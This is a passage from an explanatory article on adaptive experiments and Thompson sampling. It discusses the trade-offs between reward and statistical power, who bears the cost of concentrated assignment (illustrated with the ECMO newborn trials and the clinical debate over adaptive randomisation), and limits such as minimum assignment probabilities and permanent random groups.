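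In Williams and colleagues' simulation, Thompson sampling earned 28 more correct answers than an even split but had 25 percentage points less power. Suppose a school will replace its current hint, which works for 45% of students, with a new one that works for 55%, but only if the test finds a significant difference. The lower power then means an average of 0.025 fewer correct answers per later student. After about 1,100 later students, this loss exceeds the 28 answers gained during the experiment. A platform that never ends its experiment has no later students, so ordinary Thompson sampling may suit it better.

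Li, Rafferty and colleagues suggest penalizing longer experiments. Their score is the average reward minus w × ln(T), where T is the number of participants needed for 80% power and w is the penalty for one more participant, in units of reward. They applied it in simulations based on an experiment with six messages about exam stress. Each design tested the other messages against the first one and had to detect gaps of 2.5 exam points out of 100.

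| Design | Students needed | Average exam score | Score with w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 906 | 81.0% | 0.742 |
| Thompson sampling, simulated cut-off | 4,186 | 82.5% | 0.742 |
| Thompson sampling with 30% random assignment, simulated cut-off | 1,338 | 81.9% | 0.747 |

With the ordinary cut-off, Thompson sampling would have seemed to need only 2,767 students, but its false-positive rate would have been 7.2%. Among these three designs, the mixture scores highest when w is between about 0.006 and 0.022. Thompson sampling scores highest below that range, and the even split scores highest above it. The results also depend on assumptions about how much the messages differ, which the experimenter has to make before seeing any data.

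The two goals conflict less when the question is whether an arm beats a known standard, because the experimenter then doesn't need precise data on the inferior arms. In simulations with three arms and a standard of 50%, Li, Nogas and colleagues found that an even split needed 130 participants to reach the required power, while a version of TS-PostDiff needed 116.

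## Who bears the cost of early concentration, and what do limits on it cost?

Early participants bear most of the burden of exploration, because the rule has the least data when they arrive. Later participants benefit if the rule settles on the best arm, but bear most of the loss if it doesn't. People in smaller groups can be given an arm that is worse for them even when the rule works as designed, because it favours the arm that does best on average. Operators can limit concentration with a period of equal assignment at the start, a minimum assignment probability for every arm, or a permanent group of randomly assigned participants. An equal start does little harm but protects only against early bad luck. The other limits also help with later mistakes, but they keep sending some people to worse arms for as long as the rule runs.

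### Early and later participants

Suppose a homework site has 10,000 students and two hints whose average rewards differ by 0.3 points, with a variance of 1. By the long-run formula, Thompson sampling gives the worse hint to about 205 students, about 153 of whom are among the first 1,000. The probability that student number t gets the worse hint is roughly 22/t, or 22% for the 100th student and 0.2% for the last.

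The early students are no worse off than in an A/B test with an even split, where half of them get the worse hint. But most of the benefit of their results goes to later students.

A bad start reverses this. The early students see both hints, but nearly all the later ones get the worse one. Each of them loses only 0.3 points on average, so complaints are unlikely to reveal the mistake.

### Smaller groups with a different best arm

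Suppose hint A suits most students, but hint B works much better for 10% of them, perhaps because those students are reading in a second language.

| | Success rate with A | Success rate with B |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 students in the majority | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 students in the minority | 40% | 70% |
| All 10,000 students | 58% | 52% |

A rule that treats all students alike will give A to nearly everyone. Its regret will be low because regret is measured against the best single arm for everybody, but the minority will have about 300 fewer correct answers than if they had all seen B.

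A separate bandit for the minority would avoid most of this loss. By Lai and Robbins's formula, it would show the worse hint to about 36 of the 1,000 students and lose about 11 correct answers. But if B's success rate in this group were 45% instead of 70%, the formula's estimate of how many students would see the worse hint would exceed 1,000, so the group would be too small for its own bandit to find the better hint in time.

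Separate assignment also requires correct records of who belongs to which group. *Some Caveats for Outcome Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials* (Thall, Fox and Wathen, 2014) describes a trial of two chemotherapy treatments for soft tissue sarcoma, a type of cancer. Each patient's odds of getting each treatment depended on the type of sarcoma and on whether the patient had already had pelvic radiotherapy. Staff entered these details wrongly for many patients, which substantially changed the odds in two of the four subgroups. The odds still favoured the better treatment, but only because the same one turned out to be better in every subgroup.

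### Creators and sellers as arms

When the arms are people, such as the content creators described earlier, regret does not count their losses. Suppose a marketplace gives one of two equally good sellers only 1,000 of 10,000 views. If 1% of views lead to a sale, that seller makes 10 sales and the other makes 90. If the seller with fewer views were better but had a bad start, shoppers would lose too.

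A 5% minimum would guarantee each seller only about 500 views, or five sales. Making the shares nearly equal takes much more exploration, which raises regret when one seller is better, as Chen and Lu's trade-off between regret and variability implies.

### Arbitrary favourites among student messages

Students in one course experienced this kind of concentration in 2022, apparently with little harm. *Using Adaptive Experiments to Rapidly Help Students* (Zavaleta-Bernuy, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-week test of four versions of a homework reminder email. The researchers sent the emails in batches on four consecutive days each week and counted a click on the homework link as a success.

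In the first two weeks, Thompson sampling used its own data and data from students who were sent a message at random. In the third week, it used only its own data. The table shows the leading message after each day and the probability that Thompson sampling would assign it to the next student.

| Week | After day 1 | After day 2 | After day 3 | After day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Message 2, 66% | Message 1, 47% | Message 2, 45% | Message 2, 70% |
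| 2 | Message 4, 66% | Message 4, 60% | Message 3, 67% | Message 3, 51% |
| 3 | Message 1, 48% | Message 1, 93% | Message 1, 51% | Message 4, 43% |

Among the randomly assigned students, the four messages had an average click rate of around 19% over the three weeks. Their rates were within 2 percentage points of each other, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Getting the favourite instead of another message therefore probably made little difference to any student.

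Stopping the experiment after the second day of week 3 would have led to a very different conclusion. At that point, message 1 had a click rate of 23.3%, compared with 12.0% to 13.7% for the others, but a day later its rate had fallen to 18.3%. Zavaleta-Bernuy and colleagues suggest that an event such as a test or an assignment deadline may have changed the click rates on some days.

### The ECMO trial

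In medicine, the same kind of concentration can affect which patients survive. In the early 1980s, doctors at the University of Michigan wanted to treat newborns with severe respiratory failure in a test of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), which uses a modified heart-lung machine to oxygenate blood outside the body. These babies had at least an 80% risk of dying under conventional treatment. The doctors expected ECMO to save most of them and were reluctant to withhold it from half.

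Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, therefore used a "randomized play-the-winner" rule. It works like drawing balls from an urn:

1. The urn starts with one ball for each treatment.
2. For each baby, the statisticians draw a ball, assign that treatment and put the ball back.
3. If the baby survives, they add a ball for the same treatment. If the baby dies, they add one for the other treatment.
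4. Once they have added ten balls of one kind, they stop drawing and use the treatment with the better results.

The first baby got ECMO and survived. The second got conventional treatment and died, so the third had 3-to-1 odds of being assigned ECMO. The third and all later babies got ECMO. In total, all 11 babies given ECMO survived, and the one given conventional treatment died.

Such a lopsided result was quite likely. If every baby on ECMO survives and every baby on conventional treatment dies, each outcome adds an ECMO ball, so baby number i has a 1/(i+1) chance of getting conventional treatment. Over ten babies, two get it on average, and in about 36% of such trials at most one does. Bartlett and colleagues later wrote that starting with two or three pairs of balls would have been better. With three pairs, the chance that at most one baby gets conventional treatment falls to about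 13%.

The result did not settle the question. According to Ware (1989), *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, critics pointed out that the one baby on conventional treatment had been the sickest in the study. Another hospital had reported that all 15 of its babies survived on a modified form of conventional treatment.

Ware and colleagues in Boston ran a second trial with a different compromise. They assigned babies evenly until four in one group had died, and then gave every later baby the other treatment. Six of ten babies survived on conventional treatment, compared with nine of nine on ECMO. The next 20 babies all got ECMO, and 19 survived.

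The even split showed that doctors had badly underestimated conventional treatment. At the same hospitals in 1982 and 1983, 11 of 13 babies with the same condition had died, so the doctors expected only about one in five to survive. In the trial, six of the ten babies given conventional treatment survived. But learning this required giving those ten babies the worse treatment, and four of them died. In Michigan, only one baby received it.

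ECMO later became standard practice for newborns, and *The Story of ECMO* calls the 1985 study the critical trial. The play-the-winner rule did not become standard, and according to *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023), the controversy was a large part of the reason few trials over the next 20 years changed patients' odds of getting each treatment in response to results.

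### The dispute over adaptive randomisation

Thall and colleagues argue that adaptive randomisation, the medical name for this kind of assignment, can harm the patients it is meant to help. They simulated trials of up to 200 patients comparing two treatments, with success rates of 25% and 35%. The trials stopped early if one treatment looked clearly better. On average, Thompson sampling gave the better treatment to 66 more patients than the worse one. But in 14% of trials, it gave the worse treatment to at least 20 more patients than the better one. They attribute this to bad starts like those described earlier.

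Robertson and colleagues reply that this result holds for Thompson sampling but not for every adaptive rule. They simulated the same success rates without early stopping, and the table shows some of their results.

| Rule, 200 patients | Average extra patients on the better treatment | Chance of over 20 extra on the worse treatment | Average successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for each patient | 0 | 6.9% | 60 |
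| Even split in blocks | 0 | 0% | 60 |
| Thompson sampling | 95 | 13.7% | 65 |
| Softened Thompson sampling | 74 | 8.5% | 64 |
| Doubly adaptive biased coin | 17 | 0.3% | 61 |

Softened Thompson sampling takes the square root of each arm's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a 90/10 split becomes 75/25. The doubly adaptive biased coin targets a moderate split based on the estimated success rates, which here gives the better treatment to about 54% of patients.

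The table partly supports both sides. A rule can avoid large imbalances toward the worse treatment, but the one that did so here produced only one more success than an even split. Thompson sampling produced five more on average, but in at least one trial in 40 it gave the worse treatment to 182 more patients than the better one, which means about nine fewer successes than an even split.

Robertson and colleagues add that the risk depends on the size of the trial and on how much the treatments differ. With 654 patients, enough for an even split to detect the difference 80% of the time, Thompson sampling's chance of assigning substantially more patients to the worse treatment fell to 4.2%, and it had 24 more successes on average. With 200 patients and a better treatment that works more than about 40% of the time, simple coin tossing was more likely than any of the adaptive rules to produce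 such an imbalance.

They also disagree about how much it matters if success rates change during a trial. When Thall and colleagues let both success rates rise by 20 percentage points during the trial, Thompson sampling's false-positive rate doubled from 18% to 36%. Robertson and colleagues answer that such large changes may be rare, and that rules protecting the share of patients on the standard treatment hold up well. But they acknowledge that few researchers have measured how large these changes are in real trials.

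### Starting with equal assignment

The simplest limit on concentration is to assign participants equally until a reasonable amount of data has accumulated. In Thall and colleagues' simulations, an equal start for the first 20 patients reduced the chance of a large imbalance toward the worse treatment from 13.8% to 8.4% under Thompson sampling, and from 6.9% to 5.0% under the softened version. The equal start had almost no effect on power, but it reduced the average number of extra patients on the better treatment.

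The loss from first showing each option to the same fixed number of users doesn't grow with the total number of users. If a site shows two hints with success rates of 60% and 40% to 100 students each, it gets an average of 20 fewer correct answers than if it had shown all 200 students the better hint, whether 1,000 or a million students follow.

Starting with equal assignment also helps if early participants differ from later ones. Musabirov, Zavaleta Bernuy and colleagues (2024), in *Opportunities for Adaptive Experiments to Enable Continuous Improvement in Computer Science Education*, give the example of students who do their homework early. If these students prefer one prompt, Thompson sampling could assign it more often before the others have started. Equal assignment can partly prevent this, but only if it lasts until some late starters have taken part.

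Thompson sampling can pick an arbitrary favourite even after a long equal start. Yanez, Liut and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Students' Engagement to Reminder Emails Through Multi-Armed Bandits*, sent weekly emails with one of three subject lines to a course that began with 1,119 students. They assigned the subject lines equally for four weeks before starting Thompson sampling, which then strongly favoured one of them for several weeks. At the end of the course, the differences in open rates weren't statistically significant. The theory described earlier predicts this kind of concentration when arms are nearly equal.

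### A minimum assignment probability

A minimum assignment probability ensures that the system never stops assigning an arm. The expected loss per participant is the minimum share times the gap in success rates. The table compares Lai and Robbins's formula with a 5% minimum for two hints with success rates of 60% and 40%.

| Students | Worse hint, no minimum | Correct answers lost | Worse hint, 5% minimum | Correct answers lost |
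|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 114 | 23 | at least 500 | at least 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 170 | 34 | at least 50,000 | at least 10,000 |

The minimum does much less harm when the gap is small. On the website with click rates of 10% and 8%, showing the worse message to 5% of 10,000 visitors loses 10 clicks. Thompson sampling would usually show that message to more than 5% of visitors anyway.

In return, a neglected arm gets new data much sooner. In an earlier example, a trailing arm had 200 results that averaged 0.3 points below the leader's, and rewards had a variance of 1. Thompson sampling would assign that arm to about one in 90,000 participants. A 5% minimum would raise that to one in 20.

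Suppose the trailing arm has become 0.3 points better than the leader, and every new result is exactly that good. Its average takes about 750,000 participants to catch up without a minimum share, and about 2,700 with a 5% minimum. The arm gets only its minimum share for the first 2,100 or so. After that, its average is high enough for Thompson sampling to choose it more than 5% of the time, so it recovers faster.

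Over a million participants, the minimum loses about 15,000 points if the leader is better, but saves about 210,000 if the arms switch places at the start of that period. It is therefore worth having if the chance of such a switch is above roughly 7%. An operator who expects stable behaviour might choose a much lower minimum, such as 0.5%, which loses a tenth as many points but takes longer to correct a mistake.

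The minimum also has to shrink as the number of arms grows. With ten arms and a 5% minimum for each, 45% of participants go to the nine trailing arms. With 20 arms, the same minimum gives every arm exactly 5%, so the rule can't favour any of them.

When one arm is the existing treatment or page, protecting that arm may be enough. Offer-Westort, Coppock and Green (2021) describe a version of Thompson sampling that gives the control arm enough of each batch to catch up with the current best arm's total participants, up to a chosen limit. This keeps the most important comparison balanced without assigning more participants to every weak alternative. In a two-arm experiment, though, it moves the split back towards even.

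### A permanent random group

Instead of setting a minimum for each arm, an operator can assign a fixed share of participants at random. With two arms, a 10% random group gives each arm at least 5% of participants, so it gives up about as much reward as a 5% minimum. The rule's choices don't distort the data from this group, so the operator can analyse it as an ordinary A/B test and use it to check the rule.

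The student-message study shows how such a group can help an arm recover. After the first day of week 2, message 2 had a click rate of 8.6%, and Thompson sampling's probability of choosing it rounded to zero. But half of the students still got a random message, so some kept receiving message 2. By the fourth day, its click rate had risen to 20.9%, and its probability under Thompson sampling was back up to 11%.

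Giving Thompson sampling the random group's data doesn't always make assignment more even. Yanez and colleagues assigned half of their students at random, a quarter with Thompson sampling, and a quarter with a version that also learned from the random group. They expected this version to assign students more evenly, but it favoured the leading subject line for longer. A likely reason is that this line also led in the random group, where 60.6% of its emails were opened, compared with 58.0% and 58.5% for the others.

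A small random group may also be too small to detect a modest difference. With 10,000 visitors and a 10% random group, each of the website's two messages gets 500 randomly assigned visitors. The estimated difference in click rates has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, almost as large as the true gap of 2 points. The group could reveal a serious mistake, but not one of this size.

### Limits in health apps

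Health apps need stronger limits because their designers want to learn whether messages help, as well as to send the right ones. HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity, ran in a trial with 91 people who had mildly high blood pressure. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes how a generalised form of Thompson sampling decides five times a day whether to send an activity suggestion. According to *Did we personalize?* (2023), the app used fixed probabilities for each user's first week, then switched to the learning algorithm. It also sent nothing when that was the only ethical or feasible choice.

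Oralytics, an app that prompts people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth, also uses a generalised form of Thompson sampling. It gets its data from sensors in an electric toothbrush. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) reports that 70 people took part in the main trial for 70 days each, after a pilot with 10 people. There were two decisions a day, as *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) explains, so each person had 140 in total.

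About five people joined the main trial every two weeks, so only about 25 had started when the first group finished. If the algorithm pools everyone's data, the remaining 45 could benefit from the first group's complete record.

Designers of such trials keep the chance of a prompt well away from 0% and 100%. Suppose an app like Oralytics kept it between 20% and 80%. Even if prompts clearly helped someone, that person would get no prompt at about 28 of the 140 decisions. Limits of 5% and 95% would reduce that to about seven, but the standard error of the estimated effect for that person would then be 2.3 times as large as with an even split, compared with 1.25 times under the 20% and 80% limits.

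Skipping a useful reminder to brush does little harm, so a limit of 20% is easier to justify here than in a trial like the ECMO one. Continued variation can also show when people start to ignore the app's messages.

### Are people being used as subjects?

All deliberate exploration gives some people an arm that looks worse so that others may benefit. Some critics say this makes adaptive randomisation unethical. Doctors usually justify random assignment by equipoise, meaning uncertainty about which treatment is better. The critics argue that once the assignment odds have moved to 80 to 20, one treatment already looks better, but some patients are still given the other.

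Robertson and colleagues reply that the relevant uncertainty is disagreement among expert doctors, which can continue after the odds have moved and needn't be evenly split.

Fixed trials have the same problem, though it is easier to overlook. *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* noted in 1976 that a trial's evidence would have been almost as good if the last patient on the worse treatment had received the better one. If doctors always acted on this reasoning, no trial could produce a clear answer, and future patients would be worse off. The paper therefore defends keeping doctors unaware of the results during a trial. An adaptive rule makes this harder, because a doctor who learns the current odds of assignment also learns which treatment is ahead.

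Defenders of adaptive randomisation reply that a fixed trial exposes more people to the worse treatment. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* quotes an article by Meurer and colleagues that praises the method for "offering trial participants a greater chance of receiving superior treatments". On average this is right. In Robertson and colleagues' simulated trials of 200 patients, an even split gives the worse treatment to 100 patients, while Thompson sampling gives it to about 52 on average. But in about one in seven of the Thompson sampling trials, more than 110 patients get the worse treatment.

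Future patients can lose more from a trial's lower power than its own patients gain, as in the earlier school example. If 100,000 people will later have the disease, and the better treatment works for 35% of them instead of 25%, each percentage point of power lost means 100 fewer successes on average. For a rare disease, most patients may be in the trial, so outcomes in the trial should count for more. Robertson and colleagues say that designers almost never consider the number of future patients.

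Getting consent is also difficult. Robertson and colleagues note that patients often struggle to understand even ordinary trials, and that changing odds of assignment are even harder to explain. *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* argues that the method raises ethical challenges over patients' welfare and autonomy. In the Michigan trial, doctors asked for consent only after babies had been assigned to a treatment, and only from the parents of those assigned to ECMO.

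The objection is strongest against a permanent minimum probability, because it keeps giving people the worse arm after the evidence has become overwhelming. Medical trials usually avoid this by stopping once the answer is clear. A website with a permanent minimum has no such endpoint, so its operator must decide when an arm does enough harm to remove it, and accept that any later improvement in that arm will go undetected.
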